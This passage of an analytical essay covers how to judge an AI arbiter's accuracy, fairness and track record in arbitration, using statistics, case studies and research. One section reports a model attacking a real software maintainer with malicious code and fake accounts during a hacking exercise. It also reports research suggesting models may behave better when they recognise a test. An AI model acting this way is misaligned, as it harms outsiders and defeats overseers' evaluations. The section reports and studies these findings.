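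The sample needs to be random because the quality of the writing can affect which decisions are appealed. Suppose a human and a machine each decide 100 cases and get 20 wrong. The human's opinions are clumsily written, so the losers appeal 15 of those 20. The machine's are polished, so the losers appeal only five. If the higher court corrects every error it sees, it will reverse 15 of the human's decisions and five of the machine's, although the two were equally accurate. Hasday suggests the rate of appeal as a second measure, on the theory that losers are less likely to appeal an accurate decision, but they are also less likely to appeal one that merely reads well.

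His proposal also depends on some assumptions. Courts must assign cases at random, so that the machine doesn't get the easy ones. The higher judges must see the same evidence, which rules out cases that depend on how a witness came across in person. Above all, the higher judges must be more accurate than the lower ones. Courts already assume this, though Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". If the higher judges are wrong, a machine that matches them perfectly will be wrong too.

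Arbitration has no higher level of this kind. Courts don't usually ask whether an arbitrator got the answer right, so an arbiter could have none of its 5,000 awards annulled and still have decided hundreds of them badly. An institution could create the missing level by sending a random sample of files to panels of three senior arbitrators, who would decide each case afresh without seeing the award. It could then publish how often the panels agreed with the AI's awards and with human ones. The American Arbitration Association's documents-only cases would suit this well, because the panel could read everything the AI had read.

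### Copying the majority of arbitrators

On the process path, the machine predicts how each qualified judge would rule and then adopts the majority's answer. Hasday justifies this with the Condorcet jury theorem, which requires that judges decide independently and are right more often than not. He also assumes that the case has two possible outcomes and that each judge is equally likely to be assigned the case.

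Even then, the majority can depend on how the machine counts. Suppose three arbitrators might hear the bakery case. The machine gives two of them a two-thirds chance of deciding for the builder and the third a 100% chance of deciding for the owner. If it counts each arbitrator's more likely vote, the builder wins two to one. But if it calculates the chance of each outcome with one of the three picked at random, the owner has a 5/9 chance of winning (1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1). Hasday prefers the second method in theory, though he worries that it gives predictable judges too much influence.

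The builder's case meets few of these conditions. Parties usually choose their arbitrator, most awards are confidential, and the arbiter can award any amount up to $40,000. The machine could award the middle of its predictions, so if it predicted that the three arbitrators would award $10,000, $25,000 and $40,000, it would award $25,000. But this approach counts whatever most arbitrators would do as correct. If arbitrators as a group award builders too little, the machine will too, and scoring it this way won't reveal the error.

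The method also needs a steady supply of human decisions that the machine hasn't influenced. Hasday's example is the federal sentencing guidelines. Their drafters based them largely on past sentences, and judges then used them as a starting point, so nobody can now tell how those judges would have sentenced on their own. If arbitrators spend a few years reviewing AI drafts, their awards will stop being independent evidence of what arbitrators think.

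### Asking experts whether the reasons persuade them

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes comparing a machine's work with people's instead of looking for the correct answer. The machine and, say, ten average human performers would do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts would assess the results without knowing who produced them. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For the AI arbiter, this might mean that it and ten ordinary construction arbitrators each decide the same ten case files, and a panel of retired judges reads the 110 awards. Volokh doesn't require the machine to be perfect or to beat the best arbitrator, since most parties wouldn't get the best arbitrator.

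The panel would judge the awards by whether they were persuasive. Volokh chose this criterion because people disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and one reader may find several results defensible. In ordinary litigation, too, the side that persuades the judge wins. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have had decades of practice.

Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a father brings a baby stroller. A brilliant opinion for fining him might convince a reader that the case is close, even though the reader still thinks a fine would be wrong. A one-line opinion against the fine might be right but change nobody's mind. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Volokh counts readers as persuaded only if they end up agreeing with the opinion, whether or not it changed their minds. The brilliant opinion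 would fail his test because its reader still disagrees with it.

A more serious problem is that a good opinion can persuade readers to agree with a wrong result. An award for the builder might leave out the most damaging photograph, and a retired judge who reads only the award would never know. Thorough reasoning isn't much evidence that a result is correct either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared AI predictions in European Court of Human Rights cases with the outcomes. Across 60 sets of reasoning that people had scored, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the prediction was correct.

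A tester could check for this by having the machine write two awards on the bakery file, one for each side, and giving each to half of the panel. If most readers accept whichever award they get, they are judging the writing rather than the decision. It would also help if the panel read the whole file and wrote down a provisional answer before seeing any award.

Experts may not agree on what good reasoning is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The harshest accepted the general direction of the conclusion but gave minimal credit because the candidate hadn't cited the decisive provision, which a colleague considered implicit in the answer. One answer doesn't show how often examiners differ this widely. Agreement also varies with the question. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation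 with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), experts rated simulated mediations. Their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.61 on the risk of litigation but only 0.34 on how satisfied the parties would be.

Replacing the experts with another AI model would be far cheaper, but the model may score answers too high. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher scores than the human committee and missed many of the weaknesses the committee had found. A current model might grade better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but an institution would still have to compare its scores with those of human graders before relying on it.

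### What the available measures detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Decisions that higher judges reject; in arbitration, mainly faulty procedure | Errors nobody appeals, and errors the higher judges share |
| Expert agreement | Decisions most specialists would reject | Mistakes the specialists share |
| Complaints | Errors a loser notices, such as an overlooked invoice | Errors the loser can't see |
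| Compliance | Awards that losers refuse to obey | Wrong awards that losers obey because a court would force them |
| Repeat use | Whether the customers who choose the arbiter are satisfied | Whether the other side had a fair chance |
| Parallel decisions | How often, and in whose favour, the machine departs from human arbitrators | Which of the two was right |

Complaints, compliance and repeat use are easy to count, but all three can improve while an arbiter gets worse. Suppose Lemon switches from Opus 4.7 to ChatGPT 5.5 and wins more cases, but the extra wins are mistakes. Lemon is happy with the new model and keeps using it. Compliance is high because customers who lose have nothing to pay, and Lemon has to compensate only three customers instead of 14. Complaints may rise a little, but few people will spend an afternoon contesting a decision about $60.

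### Deciding the same cases in parallel

Parallel trials are more informative, and an institution can start one before it has issued any AI awards. That is an advantage for institutions such as the American Arbitration Association, whose AI Arbitrator still hadn't issued its first award in March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026). In the pilot that Forethought proposes, only the human arbitrator's award counts. The arbitrator should decide before seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise the comparison will partly measure how much the arbitrator defers to the AI.

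One human decision per case isn't enough to judge the machine by. If the machine disagrees with the arbitrator in 20 cases out of 100, that could be alarming or normal, depending on how often a second arbitrator would have disagreed. Suppose two arbitrators separately decide the same 100 cases and name the same winner in 80. If the machine agrees with each of them about 80% of the time, it disagrees with them no more than they disagree with each other. The most useful cases to review are those where it disagrees with both, about ten in this example. A panel could read all of them closely without knowing which answer came from the machine.

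The second arbitrator is the main expense. At the Arbitrus founders' estimate of $10,500 a case, 100 extra decisions would cost about $1 million, so an institution would probably pay for fewer. It shouldn't save money by testing only the files on which arbitrators disagree. If three arbitrators split two to one on every file, they match the majority two-thirds of the time on average, however good they are, and a machine that matches it 70% of the time will seem better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines this effect in software engineering, where researchers compare AI judges with pooled human ratings. It also recommends measuring how well an individual person agrees with the pooled rating before praising a machine's agreement with it.

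Parallel decisions can continue after an institution adopts an AI system. Hasday discusses a proposal by David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho that government agencies keep sending a random set of cases through ordinary human review. An arbitration institution that did this would have a new comparison of human and AI decisions every year, including after a change of model.

### Disputes without a right answer

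Some lawyers would say that scoring past decisions as right or wrong is misguided because hard cases have no right answer. Volokh drops correctness as his test because of this objection. Hasday replies that plenty of cases are clear, such as an ordinary truck driving through a park that bans vehicles, but accepts that many others aren't.

A decision can be wrong even when the case has no single right answer. Suppose nine construction lawyers read the bakery file. Five would award the full $40,000, and four would deduct between $5,000 and $15,000 for the leak. All nine would award something, because even the owner's roofer thinks most of the storeroom is sound. An arbiter could defensibly award $32,000, but it would be wrong to award nothing, or to award $50,000 on a claim for $40,000.

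Parts of a hard case may also have definite answers. Someone can check whether the cited rulings exist, whether the award deals with the extractor fan and whether the interest is calculated correctly. For disputed facts, Volokh suggests a separate contest with recorded testimony and documents, in which some witnesses lie, some tell the truth and some are mistaken. An institution could also build a small roof, damage it in a known way and commission reports from two roofers, so that it would know what the arbiter ought to find.

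Testers could also score the arbiter's estimates of how close cases are. In cases where it gives builders a 70% chance of winning a vote among construction lawyers, builders should win about 70% of the time. A system that gives one side a 99% chance in disputes that divide the lawyers five to four is badly overconfident, regardless of which side should win.

People who care more about predictability than correctness can judge a decision by whether it matches what the parties were told beforehand. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026), Kieffaber, who also co-wrote the Arbitrus paper, imagines a country whose AI judge gives advisory opinions before people act as well as rulings afterwards. Before signing, the builder and the owner could ask such a judge who would have to prove the cause of a leak if another firm later cut through the roof. After the dispute, they could check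 whether the award followed that answer, even if construction lawyers would never agree on what the answer should have been.

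## How far a good record supports trust in the next case

Suppose a panel of senior arbitrators has checked an AI arbiter's past decisions and found nearly all of them right. A builder and a bakery owner want to know how likely the arbiter is to decide their dispute about a leaking roof correctly. How far they can rely on its record depends on how many decisions the panel checked, how the arbitration institution picked them, and how closely those cases resemble theirs.

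### Tests that no human arbitrator could take

The Arbitrus founders estimate that a human arbitrator spends 21 hours on a case. At that rate, an arbitrator working 2,000 hours a year could decide about 95 disputes a year and would need more than half a century to decide 5,000. One configuration of an AI arbiter could decide that many in days. An institution can also run it on old case files before anybody has to accept its decisions, whereas a new human arbitrator learns by deciding real disputes.

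The institution can change one detail of a file and run it through the AI system again. If swapping the builder's and the owner's names changes who wins, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, and the institution can tell this without knowing who should have won. It can't repeat a case this way with a human arbiter, who would remember the file from the first reading.

Swapping the parties' roles takes more care. A tester could rewrite the bakery file so that the owner paid the $40,000 in advance and wants it back, keeping the roof and the two roofers the same. A different result might be legitimate, because the side that claims money often has to prove its case. The tester should ask a lawyer beforehand whether the change ought to matter, and should rerun the unchanged file, since some results change by chance.

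This is a real advantage over human arbitrators, since asking their colleagues about them reveals far less. But although an AI arbiter can decide cases cheaply, checking its decisions can be expensive. If an expert charged a human arbitrator's fee of $10,500 to check each decision, checking 300 would cost $3.15 million. An arbiter that has made 50,000 awards may therefore have a useful record of only the few hundred that were checked.

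### What a clean record rules out

If the panel checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, the arbiter's true error rate could still be above zero. An arbiter that gets 1% of cases wrong has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting 300 right in a row, and one with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. So 300 error-free decisions rule out an error rate above about 1% at 95% confidence.

If a system decides n independent cases without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Unless n is very small, p is close to 3/n.

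| Cases checked, with no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row applies to a lawyer who finds two good awards about leaking roofs in a human arbitrator's past. A few errors don't make a record useless, but they raise the upper limit on the true error rate. One error in 300 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%, and five errors with a rate of up to 3.5%.

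These limits assume that the panel notices every error. If it notices only half, 300 clean cases allow a true rate of about 2%.

They also assume that nobody picked the arbiter because its record was clean. Suppose a vendor tests 20 configurations, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 cases. There is about a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the vendor can advertise that one. Testing that configuration again on new cases would solve this problem.

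### When 1,000 cases count as 20

The 3/n rule requires independent cases, where an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. An institution could come close by drawing cases at random from all the disputes its arbiter will face. But real records tend to contain groups of related cases. If one building company supplied 1,000 of the checked cases, all under the same contract, the arbiter may simply have read that contract correctly, and the panel has learned much less than it would have from 1,000 independent cases.

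A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between errors in any two cases. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 the arbiter gets either every case right or every case wrong. With 1,000 cases and r = 0.05, the formula gives 1,000/50.95, or about 20. If all 1,000 decisions were right, the error rate could still be around 14%. (This is a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of averages and not clean records in particular.)

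More cases from the same company would hardly help. At r = 0.05, 5,000 cases are equivalent to 19.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 20. Cases from different companies would help a great deal. If the 1,000 cases came from 50 companies, 20 from each, and errors were correlated only within a company, they would be equivalent to about 513 independent ones.

Nobody can know the right value of r before looking at the errors, but relying on one model probably raises it. Among fifty human arbitrators, some would read an awkward clause correctly and the others would misread it in different ways. One model is likely to misread it the same way in most cases, because of the same consistency that makes its past decisions worth studying.

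### An average of 96.1%

Suppose an arbiter decides 98% of routine cases correctly but only 60% of hard ones. In a hard case, a correct decision might be one that most of a panel agrees with. If 5% of the cases are hard, the arbiter's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%.

Out of 1,000 cases, this arbiter gets 19 routine ones and 20 hard ones wrong, so more than half of its errors fall on the one party in twenty with a hard case. A rival that decides 95% of routine cases and 90% of hard ones correctly would have a lower average, 94.75%, but be a much better choice for the bakery.

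Averages can also mislead when an AI arbiter is compared with human arbitrators. An institution will sensibly give its AI arbiter the easier cases, as the American Arbitration Association does by starting with disputes that need no live witnesses. Suppose that its human arbitrators decide 97% of routine cases and 70% of hard ones correctly, and that 40% of their cases are hard. Their average is 86.2%, almost ten points below the AI arbiter's, although they are nearly as accurate on routine cases and more accurate on hard ones.

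The remedy is to report accuracy on hard cases separately from the rest, but a random audit contains too few hard cases for that. An audit of 300 files would include about 15. If the arbiter got nine of those right, its true accuracy on hard cases could be between 32% and 84%. Checking 150 hard cases, with the same share right, would narrow the range to about 52–68%. Reviewers also have to label the hard cases before they see the arbiter's answers, or they may be tempted to call a case hard because the arbiter got it wrong.

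### Which disputes reach a decision

Most records leave out disputes that the parties settled. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the remaining disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, reviews how well that argument has held up.

In Priest and Klein's model, each side estimates the claimant's chance of winning. They go to trial only if the claimant's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than

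(cost of a trial − cost of settling) / amount at stake,

with both sides' costs added together. If fighting over the builder's $40,000 costs the two sides $8,000 more than settling, they will fight only if their estimates are more than 20 percentage points apart.

The two sides' estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ most in close cases. In Klerman and Lee's example, a claimant whose case seems borderline estimates the chance at 50%, and a defendant who sees the facts somewhat differently estimates it at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so the builder and the owner would go to arbitration. In a weak case, the same difference of opinion about the facts gives estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they would settle.

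The best direct evidence Klerman and Lee cite comes from medical malpractice, where experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Most of the evidence points to some selection in which cases go to trial, though one study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

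Selection can also help someone who relies on a record. If the builder and the owner fail to settle, their dispute has gone through the same selection as the earlier ones, so the decided cases are a better guide to it than a sample of all disputes would be.

But an AI arbiter changes which disputes reach a decision. If it cut the extra cost of fighting from $8,000 to $2,000, disputes in which the estimates were only six points apart would start to reach a decision. Many of these would be clearer cases, so the arbiter's accuracy would rise even if the arbiter had not improved. Later, as lawyers learned to predict its decisions, they would settle the clear cases again and its accuracy would fall.

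Win rates are even harder to interpret. Priest and Klein predicted that claimants would win close to half of tried cases if both sides had the same amount at stake and could predict results very accurately. In nearly all studies that tested for a 50% win rate, the rate was different. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99% of American cases settle, but a better estimate is two-thirds, which implies that parties predict results less accurately than the model requires.

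Other models are based on the fact that one side often knows more than the other. A company such as Lemon can check its own security logs. If it refunds the customers who would have beaten it and contests the other claims, it will win most of the decided cases even if the arbiter is perfectly fair. Its 85 to 96 wins out of 99 are therefore weak evidence of bias. The differences between AI models on those 99 files are still informative, because every model judged the same selection of cases.

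Ashenfelter and Bloom studied a lopsided record of this kind in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*. In New Jersey pay disputes between police unions and public employers, some arbitrators had to pick one side's final offer, and they picked the union's in a high proportion of cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as when they could choose any figure. Unions could win more often under a neutral arbitrator by making more moderate offers.

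### Who gets to see the record

Confidentiality gives frequent users a record that nobody else has. A company that has had 1,000 disputes before the same arbiter has all 1,000 awards and the evidence behind them. A customer with one dispute has only what the institution publishes, which may not be a fair sample. If the arbiter gets 4% of cases wrong, and wrong awards are half as likely as correct ones to be published, only about 2% of the published awards will be wrong.

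The imbalance matters more with a single AI arbiter than with human arbiters who change from case to case, because everything the company learns applies to its next case. An institution could reduce the imbalance while keeping cases confidential by letting outside auditors check a random sample and publishing their counts for each type of dispute.

### What reputation does to arbitrators

Human arbitrators usually need both sides' approval to get work. Institutions often send the parties a list of names, and each side strikes out the ones it doesn't want. An arbitrator with a reputation for favouring either builders or owners would lose the other side's approval.

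The economist Orley Ashenfelter argued in *Arbitrator Behavior* (1987) that if selection works this way, the decisions of the surviving arbitrators should become "statistically exchangeable", meaning that knowing which of them will hear a case doesn't help anyone predict the award. Parties accept arbitration partly because they can't predict the outcome. If both sides knew that a particular arbitrator would decide for the builder, the owner would refuse to appoint that person.

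Arbitrators also have a reason to produce this result deliberately. *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball* (Marburger, 2018) explains that an arbitrator who wants to be rehired does well to blend in with the others.

The evidence on how thoroughly this works is mixed. Ashenfelter thought that the data available in 1987 supported exchangeability. But Bloom's *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* (1986) found that individual arbitrators differ considerably in their preferences, even though they seem to pay close attention to the facts. Bloom and Cavanagh's *An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators* (1986) found that unions and employers both prefer experienced arbitrators and lawyers, and that each side also prefers arbitrators who seem to have favoured it before. If both sides can see the record, these opposing preferences for favourable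 arbitrators keep arbitrators near the middle.

A track record doesn't keep arbitrators impartial if only one side can see it. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* models consumer finance disputes in which both sides have a say in choosing the arbitrator, but only firms know the arbitrators' habits. In the model, arbitrators who compete for work all end up leaning towards the industry. Competition makes the problem worse because favouring firms wins their approval and loses little from consumers who haven't noticed.

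Ashenfelter's argument is a problem for people who want an AI arbiter for its predictability. Once a dispute has begun, a side that can tell it will lose has no reason to accept that arbiter. A highly predictable arbiter will therefore get most of its cases from clauses that people signed before they knew which side they would be on, or that one of them never read. The American Arbitration Association's practice of letting the owner refuse the system after the claim arrives would be harder to sustain if everyone knew how the system decides.

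A vendor has some incentive to be fair, because a serious fault in its system could lose it every customer at once, whereas a human arbitrator who makes an indefensible award might lose a few appointments. The vendor could also repair the fault for all future cases, which no institution can do with 800 human arbitrators.

An AI arbitrator gains nothing from being rehired. The incentive falls on the people who configure and sell it, and they will respond to what paying customers notice, such as price, speed and well-written awards. The most important customer is often the company that writes the contract. A vendor can also withdraw a configuration with a bad record and sell another under a new name, whereas a human arbitrator cannot discard a bad record. The American Arbitration Association describes its system as "subject to ongoing evaluation". This is the right policy, but it disciplines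 a vendor only if outsiders can see the results.

### Larger claims and unfamiliar disputes

An error limit applies to cases like the ones the panel checked. To see whether the amount alone affects an arbiter, a tester can change $40,000 to $4 million throughout the bakery file and run it again. But real disputes over $4 million also involve more documents and more contested points, and the parties can afford lawyers who study the arbiter's habits. If an arbiter has a 99% chance of getting each contested point right, and its errors are independent, it will get every point right in about 98% of cases with two points but only about 82% of cases with 20.

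Unusual disputes may be missing from the record altogether, and nobody could tell from the overall score. If one case in 500 involves a roof that a second contractor altered, a random sample of 300 cases has a 55% chance of including none of them.

Parties who aren't sure whether their case is unusual can still make a rough estimate. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it resembles the checked cases, where the error rate is at most 1%, and a 20% chance that it is a new kind of dispute, where the arbiter might be wrong 40% of the time. The combined risk of error is at most 8.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the dispute is new, so a longer record of ordinary cases would barely reduce it.

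Forethought suggests starting with easier settings, such as disputes that take place entirely online, which is a sensible way to find faults without much harm. A system's record there would be good evidence of how it handles disputes over late deliveries of computer code, but would reveal very little about how it would handle a dispute over physical damage, such as a hole in a roof.

### Models that recognise a test

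A record built from tests has a further weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The clearest evidence comes from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model targeted a real software maintainer who had no part in the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. Nobody was harmed.

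*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. Once about four had been added, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it continued to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

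The gap between what the model said and what it did suggests that interviewing an AI arbiter about its principles may not reveal how it will decide cases. An arbiter might correctly explain that the side claiming money must prove its case, then fail to apply that rule halfway through a long file.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore couldn't say with confidence whether the newer models were better behaved or better at spotting tests.

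Opus 5.5 has a clean record over 300 runs, made up of three repeats of each of 100 scenarios. If all 300 runs were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%, but because of the repeats the limit may be closer to 3%. A bigger problem is that the model may have recognised the test, and more runs in the same simulation would not rule that out.

GPT-5.5 also had a clean record over 500 runs, but this is less reassuring because its written reasoning when it held back mostly concerned practical obstacles, not the harm or the limits of the task. It might have acted differently given an easier opportunity. An arbiter could likewise have a clean record on some legal question because no case had really tested the arbiter on it.

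Other work suggests that it is difficult to hide the signs of a test. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from records of real use when asked to. Anthropic warns that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test in subtler ways.

None of this shows that an AI arbiter would decide a test dispute differently from a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues studied security exercises and say they have no evidence about how far their findings extend to other situations. Arbitration is also easier to test realistically than hacking, which requires a simulated internet. A documents-only dispute is a set of files, and an institution can test the AI on genuine ones.

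The safest method is to check live cases. The arbiter decides every case in the ordinary way, and the auditors pick their sample afterwards, so nothing in the file can reveal which cases they will check. The institution can then compare the results with its earlier tests. If a panel found 3 errors in 300 test cases and 12 in 300 similar live ones, the institution would have good reason to distrust the tests, because a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

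Until an institution has done this, bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.

### How much reliance a record justifies

How good a record needs to be depends on what an error would cost. An AI-led case costs the builder $2,500 instead of $10,500, which saves $8,000, or 20% of the $40,000 claim. If the builder has a good case and a wrong decision would lose the whole claim, the AI arbiter is worth using as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the risk of error. On a $4 million claim with a saving of $80,000, it would have to add less than two percentage points.

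It takes many cases to show that an arbiter meets the stricter standard. Suppose an AI arbiter and human arbitrators each decide 600 comparable disputes and each get 10% wrong. The margin of error on the difference between them would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is too wide for the $4 million claim, but easily narrow enough for the bakery's case if the decided disputes resemble it.

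It is reasonable to demand that an arbiter's record contain no serious errors, meaning awards that no competent arbitrator would make. Demanding that a panel would have reached the same result in every case is too much to ask of any arbiter. The cut-offs below are matters of judgement, and people with little money at stake could reasonably accept less strict ones.

| Record of the exact configuration | Reasonable reliance |
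|---|---|
| Cases that the vendor chose and scored | Summaries and drafts that an arbitrator checks against the whole file |
| 60 independent cases of the same kind, scored by outsiders, with no serious errors | A non-binding opinion to help the parties settle |
| 300 such cases, and results on hard cases about as good as human arbitrators' | Binding decisions on small claims, if both sides agree after the dispute arises and either can ask for a human review |
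| 3,000 such cases, including several hundred hard ones, with a random sample of live decisions checked every year | Binding decisions without routine human review, for disputes of the same kind and size |
| Any number of cases, but none like the present dispute | Help with organising the file, while a human arbitrator decides |

No AI arbiter has published a record that meets the standard in the second row. A large institution could meet the standard in the third row if it were willing to pay for the checking. A new model version would have to qualify again.

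## Why consistent decisions can still be unfair

Consistency is part of fairness, and human decision-makers are often bad at it, but a consistent arbiter can still be biased. An AI arbiter can give the same answer on every rerun and build up a long record with few serious errors, yet award builders somewhat too little in almost every case.

### Like cases and the luck of the draw

Suppose two builders do the same work under the same contract, and both roofs leak for the same reason. An arbiter awards one $40,000 and the other $25,000. The second builder has a fair complaint even if $25,000 was defensible, because nothing in the two cases explains the difference. Consistency also helps people plan. A builder who knows how an arbiter treats later alterations can photograph a roof before another firm cuts into it.

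With human judges, the result often depends on who hears the case. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects the evidence. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented offenders, and they all chose prison in only three cases. In one case the average prison term was about a year and the longest was 15 years. The book also describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same risks separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

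*Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* describes two warning signs of unfairness. One is that judges differ from each other, and the other is that an observer can predict a judge's decision before seeing the facts. A judge that predictable may be deciding too quickly or may not care. Somebody who guessed "Lemon wins" without reading the files would have matched Claude Opus 4.8 in 94 of the 99 Kleros cases. Perhaps the complaints were weak, but such predictable decisions would not reassure a customer.

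Treating like cases alike also requires someone to decide which cases are alike. The blogger benrinker, drawing on the legal scholar Edward Levi, points out that this depends on which facts count. An arbiter might group together all roofs that a second contractor altered, or separate careful alterations from careless ones. It could apply either grouping consistently, so rerunning a case won't show which one is fair to the builder.

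### How noise turns into bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a standard formula to compare the two kinds of error. If an award's error is its distance from the correct amount, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. To see why, each error can be written as the bias b plus a remainder n that averages zero. The square of the error is then b² + 2bn + n². Over all the cases, the middle term averages zero, leaving b² plus the average of n², which is the noise squared.

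Suppose a group of human arbitrators has no bias but a lot of noise, and an AI arbiter has the opposite problem.

| | Human arbitrators | AI arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $0 | $8,000 too low |
| Noise | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Mean squared error | 100 million | 64 million + 1 million = 65 million |
| Average size of an error | About $7,980 | About $8,000 |
| Effect on 1,000 claimants together | Close to zero | $8 million too little |

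The AI arbiter is more accurate than the human arbitrators by mean squared error, but it underpays almost every claimant. The human arbitrators underpay about half and overpay the rest. A claimant who prefers a fair gamble to a near-certain loss of $8,000 therefore has good reason to want a human arbitrator.

The AI arbiter's lead also depends on squaring the errors, which makes one error of $20,000 count as much as four of $10,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of an error is almost the same for both arbiters.

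Making decisions consistent doesn't by itself make them more accurate. Suppose an institution has three arbitrators, one who always awards $10,000 too little, one who is always right, and one who always awards $10,000 too much. If the institution assigns cases at random, the mean squared error is about 67 million, all of it noise. If it instead picks one arbitrator at random to decide every case, the noise disappears, but the expected mean squared error is still about 67 million, because there is a two-in-three chance of picking someone whose mean squared error is 100 million, all of it bias. Replacing many arbitrators with one model helps only if the model's errors are smaller than theirs, or if somebody corrects its bias.

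Supporters can reply that a steady bias is easier to correct. Checking four of the AI arbiter's awards would show its average error to within about $1,000, whereas the human group would need 400 checks. The vendor could then add $8,000 to every award, and the mean squared error would fall from 65 million to 1 million. I think this is the best argument that consistency can lead to fairness. But it works only if the checkers know the correct award, and a hard case may not have one. Someone also has to want the correction, and the company that pays for the service may benefit from the low awards.

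Some evidence that AI is more accurate than judges is evidence about noise, meaning how much decisions vary. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the average sentence that judges chose. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper states that nobody knows the correct sentence and calls the average a conservative benchmark. But a model that always gave the judges' average would get a perfect score, however harsh that average was.

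*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that the models decided more consistently than human participants but were still biased. The models convicted in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the humans. Both were biased against White defendants, but only the models judged guilt noticeably more likely when the accuser had reported the offence sooner.

### A war crimes appeal and a damages cap

The examples so far assume that a correct award exists and that a departure from it is an error. Two experiments comparing AI with federal judges cast doubt on the second assumption.

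Spamann and Klöhn ran the first experiment before language models were available. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) describes how 31 federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the general "specifically directed" this support towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required such proof, and others received one that didn't. The researchers also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

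The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but their rates of upholding the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. The researchers also gave the case to 91 law students, who instead followed the law and ignored the defendant's character (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023). In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which decided like the students.

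Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like a judge. For instance, they asked it to predict how a panel would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), by Posner and Saran, uses a car accident case because it is closer to a judge's ordinary work than a war crimes appeal. A passenger is severely injured in a friend's car, and a court values the pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would award the full amount, while Kansas law, as it then stood, would cap the award at $250,000. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies. In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident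 happened. In others the judge sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the experiment, took this to be the state where both friends lived.

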